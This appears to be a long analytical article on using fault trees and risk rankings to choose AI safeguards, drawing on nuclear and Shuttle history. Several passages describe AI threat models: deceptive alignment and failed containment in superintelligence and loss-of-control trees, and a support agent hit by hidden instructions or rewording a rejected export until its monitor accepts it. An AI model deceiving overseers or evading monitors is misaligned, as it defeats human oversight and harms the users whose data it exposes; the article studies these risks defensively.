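The total is 4.3 percent with every input at the low end of its range and 30.1 percent with every input at the high end. These are the most extreme results the ranges allow, so they are not directly comparable with a 90 percent interval. A fairer comparison keeps the preprint's distributions but assumes the errors are fully shared, so all inputs are high or low together. The 90 percent interval then runs from 6.4 to 23.5 percent, more than five times as wide as the published one.

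The inputs probably share some error, since most of them come from the same few sources. The preprint contrasts its narrow interval with the much wider spread of expert opinion, including one range of 10 to 80 percent, and attributes the difference to the model's consistency. But the interval is narrow mainly because the model draws its inputs independently, and independent draws cannot show whether the experts were wrong in the same direction.

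### A tree without probabilities

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), a predecessor of the preprint, presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Barrett and Baum left out the probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Their tree therefore avoids the preprint's numerical problems, but it cannot rank pathways numerically.

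Its upper part would resist ranking even with numbers. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to occur:

- A runaway improvement to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so ruling out any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Each condition therefore has a Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance of 100 percent, whatever its probability. A useful ranking would have to come from the lower levels of the tree, where a condition can arise in several ways.

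Part of the logic in Barrett and Baum's fault tree is uncertain. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the AI at the start, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or all four are necessary, so the tree has a gate labelled "AND/OR?".

The choice of gate greatly affects how much risk a safeguard removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four measures fails independently with a probability of 0.2. If one working measure is enough, the chance that all four fail is 0.0016, and perfecting any one of them removes the whole risk. If all four are necessary, the chance of failure is 0.59, and perfecting one removes only 17 percent of it. The paper suggests giving each version of the gate a probability. With equal odds, perfecting one measure would remove 18 percent of the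 risk, because nearly all the risk comes from the case where all four are necessary.

Most fault trees for AI, including the one from June 2026, fix the gates and treat only the probabilities as uncertain. This seems reasonable for the support agent, because its engineers know whether an export has to pass both checks. Fixing the gates is harder to defend for safeguards that nobody has built yet.

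Barrett and Baum also add possible interventions to the tree, such as boards that review risky research. They draw a separate arrow from each intervention to every event it could affect, because it may work better on some than on others. For instance, reviewers might easily spot a large project that imitates the brain but miss an intelligence that emerges from existing networks. The June preprint also lists a safeguard under several threats, but it gives that safeguard the same failure probability every time. The safeguard's FV could be quite different if it worked well against one threat and badly against another.

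### Ranking in bands

Another way to handle uncertain probabilities is to use wide bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors assign each scenario one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. Most of the likelihood levels span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The severity levels have thresholds of 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, or comparable harm of other kinds. Because these thresholds rise steeply, very different dangers can share a risk level. For example, level 5 includes both a chance above 1 in 10 of at least 20 deaths and a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million of at least 3.5 million deaths.

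Such a scale avoids a weakness of the June preprint, which also ranks consequences but scores their severity from 1 to 10. Extinction or disempowerment scores 10 and economic breakdown scores 7, which makes extinction or disempowerment less than one and a half times as bad. When consequences are weighted by these scores and by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail, lasting control by non-human values contributes 25 percent of the expected severity, and extinction or disempowerment contributes 16 percent. A steeper scale could easily reverse that order.

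The preprint's overall severity score of 1.85 is also misleading. The formula multiplies severity by the chance of losing control, but the preprint describes the result as the expected severity if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would keep the outcome fairly mild. When the chance of losing control is removed from the formula, the published inputs give a score of about 14 on a ten-point scale. The score can exceed ten because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.

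Probability bands hide most of the differences that matter to a buyer of safeguards. All six pathways in the loss-of-control tree, at 1.5 to 2.7 percent, fall in the band from 1 to 10 percent. The support agent's four pathways, at 0.2 to 0.6 percent, all fall in the band below it. In neither case could a buyer tell from the bands which pathway to address first. That may fairly reflect the evidence for the loss-of-control tree, where small errors change the order, but for a support agent with good test data, it would discard useful information.

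Wisakanto and colleagues also report the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that an average cannot hide a serious danger. The highest level is more useful for warning of danger than for deciding how to divide a budget. If assessors classed all six losses of control as globally catastrophic, each would have level 9. Eliminating five of them would remove about four-fifths of the risk but leave the overall level at 9.

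When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest estimate. This guards against complacency, but it also lets one danger outrank another simply because the assessors disagree about it more.

The method aims mainly for breadth, and Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and points of access. For each, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. The question resembles the one behind RAW, but its purpose here is to find scenarios rather than score them. A practical drawback, according to Murray and colleagues, is that the search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

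### Ranking the causes of an increase

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, and which factors account for the increase. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

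FV would be useless here because harm falls to zero if any of the four factors does, so each has an FV of 100 percent. The researchers use Shapley values instead, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its contributors. It averages the effect of changing each factor over every order in which the factors could change. For a product, measured on a logarithmic scale, the result is simple. If B is a factor's value without AI and U its value with AI, its share is:

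Share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ) / Σ |ln(Uⱼ / Bⱼ)|

In an invented example, AI raises the number of attackers by 50 percent, attempts by 10 percent and damage by 20 percent, and doubles the chance of success. Together, these changes almost quadruple the expected harm. The chance of success accounts for about 50 percent of the increase, the number of attackers for 29 percent, damage for 13 percent and attempts for 7 percent.

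The researchers hope that defenders will use such results to set priorities. But halving any of the four factors halves the harm, regardless of how much AI increased that factor. A measure that halves the number of attempts would therefore reduce harm as much as one that halves the chance of success, even though attempts account for only 7 percent of the increase. The ranking can guide spending only if the factors that AI has changed most are also the cheapest to reduce.

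The results give no simple order. With AI systems of autumn 2025, the models estimate more expected harm than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. No factor is the largest contributor in all nine, and the number of attempts never is. The researchers also rank the stages of an attack by how much AI helps. Their summary puts getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final disruption at the top, and the detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. Even for these stages, the order varies between scenarios, and in some AI appears to make getting into a network harder.

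Some of the apparent decreases probably result from how the inputs to the risk models were estimated. Language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attacks without AI. Suppose the typical damage without AI is $1 million, but a few huge losses raise the mean to $2 million. If a simulated expert raises the typical damage to $1.2 million but leaves out the huge losses, the mean falls to $1.2 million. The risk model would then show AI reducing mean damage by 40 percent, even though the simulated expert's estimate of the damage from a typical attack went up.

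The simulated experts may also have distorted the rankings by underestimating quantities. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. If the same happened in the other eight scenarios, the rankings would overstate the role of success rates and understate the role of attacker numbers and damage.

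The models handle dependence better than the loss-of-control tree. Experts estimate the chance of each stage given that the previous stage succeeded, so multiplying the estimates is more reasonable. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so it doesn't mix an optimist's low estimates with a pessimist's high ones. The June preprint could not do this because its inputs came from scattered texts.

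The study also ranks the factors by how much each contributes to the uncertainty, using Borgonovo's measure. All four contribute about equally, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) ranked the stages of cyberattacks by cost instead. They defined a bottleneck as a stage that took at least 10 percent of the attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduced that cost. Murray and colleagues think that likelihood can also identify bottlenecks and may apply to more kinds of risk. An advantage of using cost is that it can account for attackers trying their weakest stage more often when it becomes cheaper.

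### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Another 2026 proposal, by Jackson and a partly different team, uses a Bayesian network to decide whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a preset limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes both defences and attackers' abilities, and directly represents the dependence between them.

It is designed to answer a yes-or-no question, not to rank safeguards. An analyst could adapt it to rank them by calculating an FV for each safeguard, with crossing the limit as the top event. The scores would then account for common-cause failures.

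The network can require many estimates. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their eight combinations, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024. The network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence, without an extension.

The five approaches differ so much in what they rank that their results can't be compared directly:

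| Approach | What it ranks | Measure | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence tree (2016) | Nothing numerically | None | Some gates left open |
| Banded method (2025) | Features of an AI system | Highest risk level among the scenarios | Judged within each scenario |
| Cyber models (2025) | Causes of the increase in harm | Shapley share on a logarithmic scale | Each stage depends on the one before |
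| Bayesian network (2026) | Nothing directly | Chance of crossing a threshold | Part of the network |
| Loss-of-control tree (2026) | Groups of threats and safeguards | Change in the total across each group's range | All inputs independent |

### Agreement on the order

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts, who did not agree on which type of model is best. According to the report, most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

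Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The loss-of-control tree's 23 inputs have 253, far more than any panel of experts could assess one by one. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small, and warn that modelling every dependence can add more uncertainty than it removes. They also suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If two models give very different estimates of the damage but rank interventions A, B and C in the same order, the matching ranking is a good sign, and for some decisions it may matter more than whether either estimate is accurate.

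Comparing the two versions of the loss-of-control tree, one with independent safeguards and one with safeguards that fail together, is a small test of this idea. Their totals differ by a factor of three. Deceptive alignment is the largest threat in both, but the results for misuse differ. The safeguard results are more similar. Scalable alignment ranks first in both versions, with an FV of 47 percent in one and 54 percent in the other, and compute controls rank second, with 46 and 50 percent. Governance ranks third in the first version, while interpretability and monitoring ranks third in the second.

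This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions use the same threats, safeguards and probabilities. An error in the 45 percent failure rate for scalable alignment, for example, would affect both. Agreement between models is stronger evidence when different people built them from different sources, but that is hard to arrange while the field relies on the same few surveys and reports. Weather forecasters can also give more weight to the models that have predicted best in the past, whereas models of AI catastrophe have no record of past predictions to compare.

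The workshop report proposes a related test for a single model: whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. The results of a simple version of this test are mixed for the loss-of-control tree. An error of 10 percent in all the inputs is enough to change the leading threat, but governance would overtake scalable alignment and compute controls only if every input were more than about 1.5 times its true value. The order of scalable alignment and compute controls is too close to call, though their lead over the other safeguards is fairly robust.

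Jackson and colleagues say a stable order is a sign that a model is internally coherent, not that it is accurate. They suspect that many current models cover only part of the possible harm and so underestimate the total. They consider this a serious problem for setting a safety threshold but less so for choosing between safeguards, where a rough sense of direction may be enough. It is enough only if the missing scenarios don't favour a different safeguard.

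They also propose testing the inputs. Some developers already run trials that measure how much better novice hackers do with unrestricted access to an AI model. Before using the results to update a risk model, researchers could compare them with the risk model's matching estimate. If the few estimates that can be tested differ greatly from the trial results, that would be a reason to distrust the rest.

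## How fault-tree rankings have held up in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear and aerospace engineers ranked failures decades ago with little data, and some of the accidents they were trying to prevent later happened. Their rankings can be checked against a long record of accidents, which models of AI failure lack.

### What the Reactor Safety Study ranked first

The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor as reactor regulator, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 after earlier attempts to estimate accident risk had gone badly. In the 1960s, a contractor had put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. Bartel (2016) calls these figures impossibly optimistic in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the NRC, and says officials traced much of the error to common-cause failures. Norman Rasmussen,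 the engineering professor who led the new study, warned before it began that a lack of data could make its results inaccurate too.

His team modelled two reactors, one of each main American type. The fault trees ranked other failures above large pipe breaks, which drain a reactor's cooling water quickly and had until then been the main focus of safety work. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979) recalculated how much each failure contributed to public risk. In the pressurised-water reactor, the largest contributor was the failure of check valves (one-way valves) in a low-pressure cooling system, followed by transients (disturbances such as a loss of outside power) and leaks through holes of half an inch to two inches. Large breaks contributed less than some individual components. In the boiling-water reactor, transients accounted for almost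 all the risk.

Parkinson and colleagues also calculated that making any one safety system or class of component 100 times more reliable would have cut the public risk by less than half, so none had an FV above about 0.5. They concluded that checking that the most sensitive systems kept to their assumed failure rates would help more than refitting existing reactors. The support agent's configuration fault led to similar advice. But Rasmussen was re-examining his own study, and two power companies with an interest in avoiding refits had paid for the work.

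Testing the check valves was a cheap remedy. Yearly tests would make the failure about ten times less likely and move it from first place to third, and monthly tests would make it almost insignificant. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, note that the affected reactors had already dealt with the problem. The ranking had led to a repair, which put the ranking out of date within three years. A company that acted on its own ranking would also put it out of date. With an AI system, a supplier's update could also change the order without any action by the company.

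### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

In 1977, after complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel, which included past critics and defenders, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that its error ranges were "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, poor treatment of common-cause failures and faulty statistics. Rasmussen's team had also overstated some risks, for example by not counting operators' ability to improvise during an accident.

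Lewis and colleagues thought much better of the ranking, and counted the relative probabilities of different accidents among the study's main successes. They wanted the NRC to rely on these probabilities far more when setting priorities for research and enforcement. The study had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important, but the NRC had not shifted enough of its effort towards them.

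This support was conditional on having either adequate data or experts who could supply credible probabilities. Without either, analysts should use the trees to find accident sequences, state the limits of their knowledge and give only upper or lower bounds. That advice would apply to much of an AI deployment's tree. For example, the company running the support agent might do better to give only a bound for the probability of a configuration fault.

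The reviewers were also not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk. A failure can rank low because it is unlikely or because nobody has modelled it properly.

The nuclear industry defended the Reactor Safety Study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that they were probably too high and, if too low, were off by at most a factor of four. The NRC nevertheless withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary in January 1979.

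### The test at Three Mile Island

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Bartel's account allows a comparison with the study:

| | Reactor Safety Study | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Type of accident | Small leaks are a main contributor | A relief valve stuck open, which had the effect of a small leak |
| Role of people | Human error is important | Operators misread ambiguous instruments |
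| Sequence of events | No sequence in which operators switch off pumps they need | Operators switched off pumps they needed |
| Outcome | The containment building holds after severe core damage | Melted fuel stayed in the reactor vessel, and only a little radiation escaped |

The study had therefore ranked the right kind of accident highly but missed how it happened. That difference matters when choosing safeguards, because more reliable pumps would not have helped once the operators had switched them off, whereas clearer instruments might have. The mismatch arose partly because the damaged reactor was a different make from the one in the study.

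One accident is weak evidence for a ranking, but it is stronger evidence against the earlier focus on large breaks. It also raises doubts about the study's estimate of the total chance of a core melt, about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 1.5 percent chance of a melt among them. The accident could have been bad luck, but it fits the reviewers' view that the error ranges were too narrow.

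Later experience has largely supported the top of the ranking. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later directed the NRC's research, said in 2015 that the study had captured all the important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1150*, a study of five plants published in 1990, reached similar results with 15 more years of data. But it advises caution about any calculated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the analysts may have missed some events.

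The Reactor Safety Study had identified a total loss of electric power as an important danger before the Fukushima accident of 2011. At Fukushima, the emergency generators started normally after the earthquake, but the tsunami rose about eight metres above the height the plant was built to withstand, and five of the six units lost all alternating current. An analyst could have ranked the loss of power correctly and still missed that a tsunami could disable so many safeguards at once.

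Estimates of human error have remained a weak point. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, argues that the risk studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. The same problem arises in estimating how often the support agent's human reviewer misses a case, although planted cases make that rate easier to measure than operators' behaviour in a rare emergency.

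Reactors are also an easier case than AI agents. They consist largely of pumps, valves and cables that engineers understand well, and a plant runs for decades on much the same design. A ranking from 1975 still described American plants in 1979, whereas AI models go through several generations in four years. Drawing the tree also corrected the industry's intuition about large breaks by showing that a less dramatic failure deserved more attention. This benefit carries over best to AI, and it did not require precise probabilities.

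### Apollo and the Space Shuttle

When an early estimate of Apollo's chance of success was unacceptably low, NASA turned to failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues classify this method as qualitative. They also observe that combinations of frequent, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than one rare disaster, and engineers who list failures part by part can easily miss such combinations.

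NASA gave up the method because of the total failure probability it produced, and the NRC nearly did the same in 1979. In both cases, doubts about the total also discredited the ranking, which may have been sounder. A company that wants to use only the ranking might avoid this by not putting the total at the top of its report.

NASA had no credible estimate of the Shuttle's risk before the Challenger accident. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA went on to lose two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers' rate.

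Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA used its latest risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to a press report reposted by collectSPACE, a spaceflight history site, the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981. The programme's average loss rate was 1 in 68, so the earliest flights were probably riskier than even the engineers' figure suggested.

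The programme's manager, John Shannon, said "there was no way to know at the time". That is true of the exact figure, but the engineers had come much closer than the managers. The model used for the recalculation included what NASA had learned from both accidents, so the result can't show whether a fault tree drawn in 1981 would have ranked their causes highly.

The changes in risk over time are more relevant to AI. *Shuttle Risk Progression (2013)* reports that the risk changed in steps instead of declining smoothly, and that it could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. AI systems also change in steps, and a new model that handles more of the support agent's work could find more ways around the monitor, so the company could not assume that a newer system was safer.

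NASA eventually used its risk model to make decisions. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how managers first used it to evaluate upgrades, such as an electric power unit, and later to decide whether a Shuttle was ready to fly. This shows that managers found the model useful, but comparing flights with and without the changes its results supported would provide stronger evidence.

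### When separate teams analyse the same plant

A direct way to test a risk analysis is to have several teams do it independently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised such exercises for nuclear systems in the 1980s, and a later European project, ASSURANCE, did the same for a chemical plant.

*Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (Miller, 2018) summarises the chemical exercise. Six consultancies received identical information, and the organisers shared every question and answer with all of them. The highest estimate of risk was still more than 10,000 times the lowest for three of the plant's eleven systems. After the teams aligned their assumptions, the gap narrowed to about a factor of 100, except for one system where it stayed at 10,000. The exercise's final report attributed the remaining differences to "analysts guessing".

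The spread in the teams' estimates varied across the eleven systems, so the teams must have disagreed about how the systems compared with each other. If each team had only set every risk too high or too low by a single factor, the spread would have been the same for all eleven systems and the rankings would have matched. Miller gives the spread for each system but not each team's order, so it is unclear whether they agreed on the most dangerous one.

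The chemical plant was conventional, and analysts of an AI agent would have less experience to draw on, so they could easily disagree as much. The support agent's tree is small enough that the company could check this by having two people draw the tree and estimate the probabilities separately, then compare their top two or three failures before discussing them.

### Software in reactor protection systems

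Many newer reactors use software to detect danger and shut the reactor down. This software is the closest precedent for an AI component in a fault tree, because it does not wear out and may never have failed in service. Copies of the same program contain the same faults, so analysts usually treat a serious software fault as one basic event that disables every copy at once.

The probability of a software failure can come from tests, operating experience or judgement, and the first two seldom suffice. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Operating experience from another plant may not apply, because the program may have received different inputs there. Analysts therefore rely heavily on their judgement of how carefully the developers worked. Some start from the failure-probability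 bands in the safety standard IEC 61508. The second-highest of its four levels corresponds to between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 10,000. These bands are design targets, and following the recommended practices does not prove that a program meets them.

A ranking can survive such guesswork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protection system has two identical channels, that each channel's hardware fails independently once in 1,000 demands, and that one software fault would disable both:

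| Judged probability of the software fault | Chance that both channels fail | FV of the software fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000101 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000011 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.50 |

The software ranks first unless the original guess of 1 in 10,000 was at least 100 times too high. Over the same range, the system's chance of failure changes by a factor of 50. The order is stable because one software fault is enough to make the system fail, while the hardware makes it fail only when two failures coincide, which rarely happens.

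The support agent's tree has no such gap, since an error of a factor of two can change which failure ranks first. Judging a component by how carefully people built it also works less well for AI. A reactor protection program reads a limited set of sensor signals and follows a specification that reviewers can compare with the code. Reviewers can't check a language model this way, and knowing how a developer trained it does little to help them estimate how often it will miss a disguised export.

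For some digital systems, even the idea of a component's failure probability is doubtful. Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, a 2011 Finnish nuclear research report, considers models in which each variable can take several values and affect later ones through feedback. The danger may be that a variable keeps the same value for too long, so no single value has to count as a failure. Karanta adapts Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance by adding up the combinations of events that include the variable at any value and any time.

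Such a model could represent an agent that rewords a rejected export until the monitor accepts it, which an ordinary fault tree can't represent. The analyst would have to choose how many rounds to include, and Karanta notes that no formal method exists for finding the shortest period that reveals every relevant combination. The model would also need the probability of each change between rounds, which experts may find harder to estimate than a single miss rate.

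### The case for dropping the numbers

Miller, a British safety consultant, used quantified risk assessment for ten years and then gave it up. He says it produced no new safety insights and "simply put a number on things that were already understood". It also left out factors it could not model, which hid some of the cheaper ways to reduce risk. He now justifies each safeguard in words, using the physical causes of an accident and the evidence on what would stop it. By his account, regulators have accepted this approach and his clients have saved money.

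Miller's best example is a misleading ranking from oil and gas plants. Models of these plants often link leaks to pieces of equipment, such as the flanges that join pipes, so some companies welded their pipes together to lower the calculated risk. But flanges let workers isolate and maintain safety equipment, so Miller thinks the change made those plants more dangerous. Similarly, a company could improve the support agent's score by removing a review step that appears in the tree, but lose a benefit the tree leaves out.

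Miller also rejects the argument that a ranking can be right when the probabilities are wrong. If two risks are estimated at 5 and 4, and each estimate could be off by 1 in either direction, the first risk could be larger than the second by as much as 3 or smaller by as much as 1. If both estimates were instead ten times too large or too small, the size of the difference would be as uncertain as the risks themselves.

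His arithmetic is right, but it undermines a ranking less than he suggests. In the first case, if all errors within the range are equally likely and independent, the larger estimate still belongs to the larger risk seven times out of eight. In the second case, the order never changes, but the value of a repair does, which matters when the company compares the benefit with the cost.

Miller's other illustration has ten equally spaced risks, each with a 95 percent interval as wide as the whole range. He is right that nobody could put all ten in the right order, since neighbours would change places about 38 percent of the time. He also concludes that the highest and lowest could easily change places, but if the errors are independent, they would do so only about 0.3 percent of the time. Real intervals can be wider, as he says, but a buyer of safeguards often needs only to separate the top few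 risks from the bottom few.

The nuclear record also contradicts the claim that quantification yields no insights, at least outside Miller's industry. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to the check valves and small leaks. Miller could fairly reply that much of this insight came from the trees' logic rather than the probabilities.

Cunningham's *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making* explains that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilities alongside fixed engineering requirements, including safety margins and several layers of protection. The ranking helps the NRC decide what to address first, but a low rank does not by itself cancel a requirement. For example, when the NRC learned that debris could block emergency cooling systems, its staff proposed dealing with the more likely pipe breaks, up to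 14 inches across, in the short term and allowing more time for larger ones.

This is a strong reply to Miller, because an error in the ranking then delays a protection instead of removing it. The reply is less reassuring for AI. Nuclear regulators based their fixed requirements on decades of tests and operating experience, but a company deploying an agent has few comparable rules to rely on if its ranking is wrong.

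## From a ranking to a budget for safeguards

Suppose the support agent's company can spend 3 units of money on safeguards and has three to choose from. Their costs and effects are invented, like the tree's probabilities:

| Safeguard | Effect | Cost | FV of the event | Cut in total risk | Cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitor | M falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 3 | 0.66 | 33% | 11% |
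| Permission audit | C falls from 0.01 to 0.001 | 1 | 0.33 | 30% | 30% |
| Input screening | I falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | 2 | 0.55 | 27% | 14% |

A manager who started at the top of the FV ranking would buy the monitor, which uses up the whole budget. The probability of a serious release in a year would fall from 0.0131 to 0.0088. The audit and the screening together cost the same and would lower the probability to 0.0067, although the failures they address, the configuration fault and hidden instructions, both rank below the monitor's misses.

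### What FV leaves out

The better monitor still misses half of what the old one missed, so it reduces the total risk by only half of its event's Fussell-Vesely importance (FV). The audit removes nine-tenths of the risk from an event with a smaller FV, so it reduces the total risk by almost as much. It also costs a third as much as the monitor, but FV does not include cost.

Safeguards can also overlap. The audit alone cuts the risk by 30 percent and the screening alone by 27 percent, but together they cut it by only 49 percent because both act on pathway I-C. The audit and the monitor act on different pathways, so their cuts of 30 and 33 percent add up to 63 percent.

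FV still gives an upper limit on what a safeguard could be worth. If a serious release would cost the company $5 million (again an invented figure), a perfect configuration would save only 0.0043 × $5 million, or about $22,000 a year. The company can reject without further study any configuration product that costs more than that.

### Ranking by cost-effectiveness

One improvement is to rank the safeguards by how much risk each removes per unit of cost. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested this in simulations. Simple formulas that ignore cost, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60 percent of the maximum risk reduction possible for the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

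The simulations assumed that the safeguards did not interact. A company choosing among three safeguards has a small budget and some interaction, so it can't count on the same result. These are the best purchases for the support agent at each budget:

| Budget | Best purchase | Probability of a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Audit | 0.0092 |
| 3 | Audit and screening | 0.0067 |
| 4 or 5 | Audit and monitor | 0.0048 |
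| 6 | All three | 0.0035 |

With a budget of 4, a company following the cost-effectiveness ranking would buy the audit and then the screening, and the remaining unit would be too little to buy anything else. Its risk would be 0.0067, but a different purchase within the same budget would reduce it to 0.0048. The best purchase includes the screening at a budget of 3, leaves it out at 4 and includes it again at 6. A company that expects more money next year should therefore plan both years together.

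When there are only a few safeguards to choose from, it is easier to recalculate the fault tree for every combination the budget allows than to look for a better ranking formula. Three safeguards give eight possible combinations and ten give 1,024, few enough to calculate in a spreadsheet.

### Safeguards that succeed or fail together

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas* deals with the favourable case in which the risks are independent. An earlier paper by the same author, *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009), makes the more basic objection that working down a priority list fails to achieve the greatest benefit when the effects of the measures are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. Cox also co-wrote the critique of terrorism risk analysis with Brown.

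For example, suppose two filters for hidden instructions use the same technique. Each has a 60 percent chance of working against this year's disguises, and they either both work or both fail. A third filter uses a different technique and has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A ranking puts the two similar filters first, but buying both gives the same 60 percent chance of protection as buying one. Buying one of them and the third filter raises the chance that at least one works to 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 percent.

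A score for a single filter cannot show this, because the value of the third filter depends on what else the company buys. Cox names scoring systems in homeland security, environmental management and information security that ignore such correlations, and recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of measures. This objection is hard to dismiss for an AI deployment, since products built on similar language models tend to miss the same cases. But the company would have to measure or guess the correlations before it could run the optimisation.

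### How one estimate can reverse the choice

The case for the audit and the screening depends heavily on the estimate for C, the chance of a configuration fault. If the other inputs are right and the audit still cuts C tenfold, the two options leave the same risk when:

0.44 × (0.01 + 0.99C) = 0.32 × (0.02 + 0.098C)

The left side is the risk with the better monitor, and the right side is the risk with the audit and the screening. They are equal when C is about 0.005, half its estimated value. Below that, the monitor is the better purchase because the fault that the audit repairs rarely occurs.

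The company can work out a similar reversal point for each input, assuming that each safeguard keeps its proportional effect:

| Input | Estimate | The monitor is the better purchase if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| M: monitor misses the attempt | 0.1 | Above 0.20 |
| R: reviewer misses the attempt | 0.2 | Above 0.40 |
| C: configuration fault | 0.01 | Below 0.005 |
| I: hidden instruction | 0.3 | Below 0.03 |
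| E: agent's own error | 0.2 | Above 0.72 |

A twofold error in M, R or C is enough to reverse the choice, while the estimate of I would have to be ten times too high to do so. If M, R and C have independent errors with an error factor of 3, there is about a 27 percent chance that the monitor is the better purchase.

In the row for R, the rate could easily be 50 percent instead of 20 if the two checks tend to miss the same attempts. The new monitor would then leave a risk of 0.0153, compared with 0.0163 for the audit and the screening. This assumes that the attempts the new monitor misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than those the old one missed. If the upgrade catches only the easy cases and the reviewer misses 80 percent of the rest, the new monitor would leave a risk of 0.0218, and the audit and the screening would again be better.

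How attackers respond matters less here. If they tried harder and brought I back up to 0.25, the audit and the screening would leave a risk of 0.0084, still slightly below the 0.0088 left by the monitor.

### What it is worth to check first

The company could try to improve its estimates before buying anything. The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a decision. It comes entirely from cases where the knowledge would change the decision.

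Suppose that C is either 0.002 or 0.018, with equal probability, so that its average is still 0.01:

| True value of C | Risk with the monitor | Risk with the audit and screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0053 | 0.0065 |
| 0.018 | 0.0122 | 0.0070 |
| Average | 0.0088 | 0.0067 |

Without further information, the company should buy the audit and the screening, which gives an average risk of 0.0067. If it could learn C first, it would buy the monitor in the first case and the audit and the screening in the second, bringing the average risk to 0.0061. Knowing C would therefore lower the yearly probability of a release by 0.0006 on average, which is worth about $3,000 a year if a release costs $5 million.

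Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe this quantity, the expected value of partial perfect information, as an upper bound on the benefit of learning about an input. A real investigation is worth less because it leaves some doubt. They recommend the measure because managers can compare it with the cost of a study, whereas most sensitivity measures only rank the inputs.

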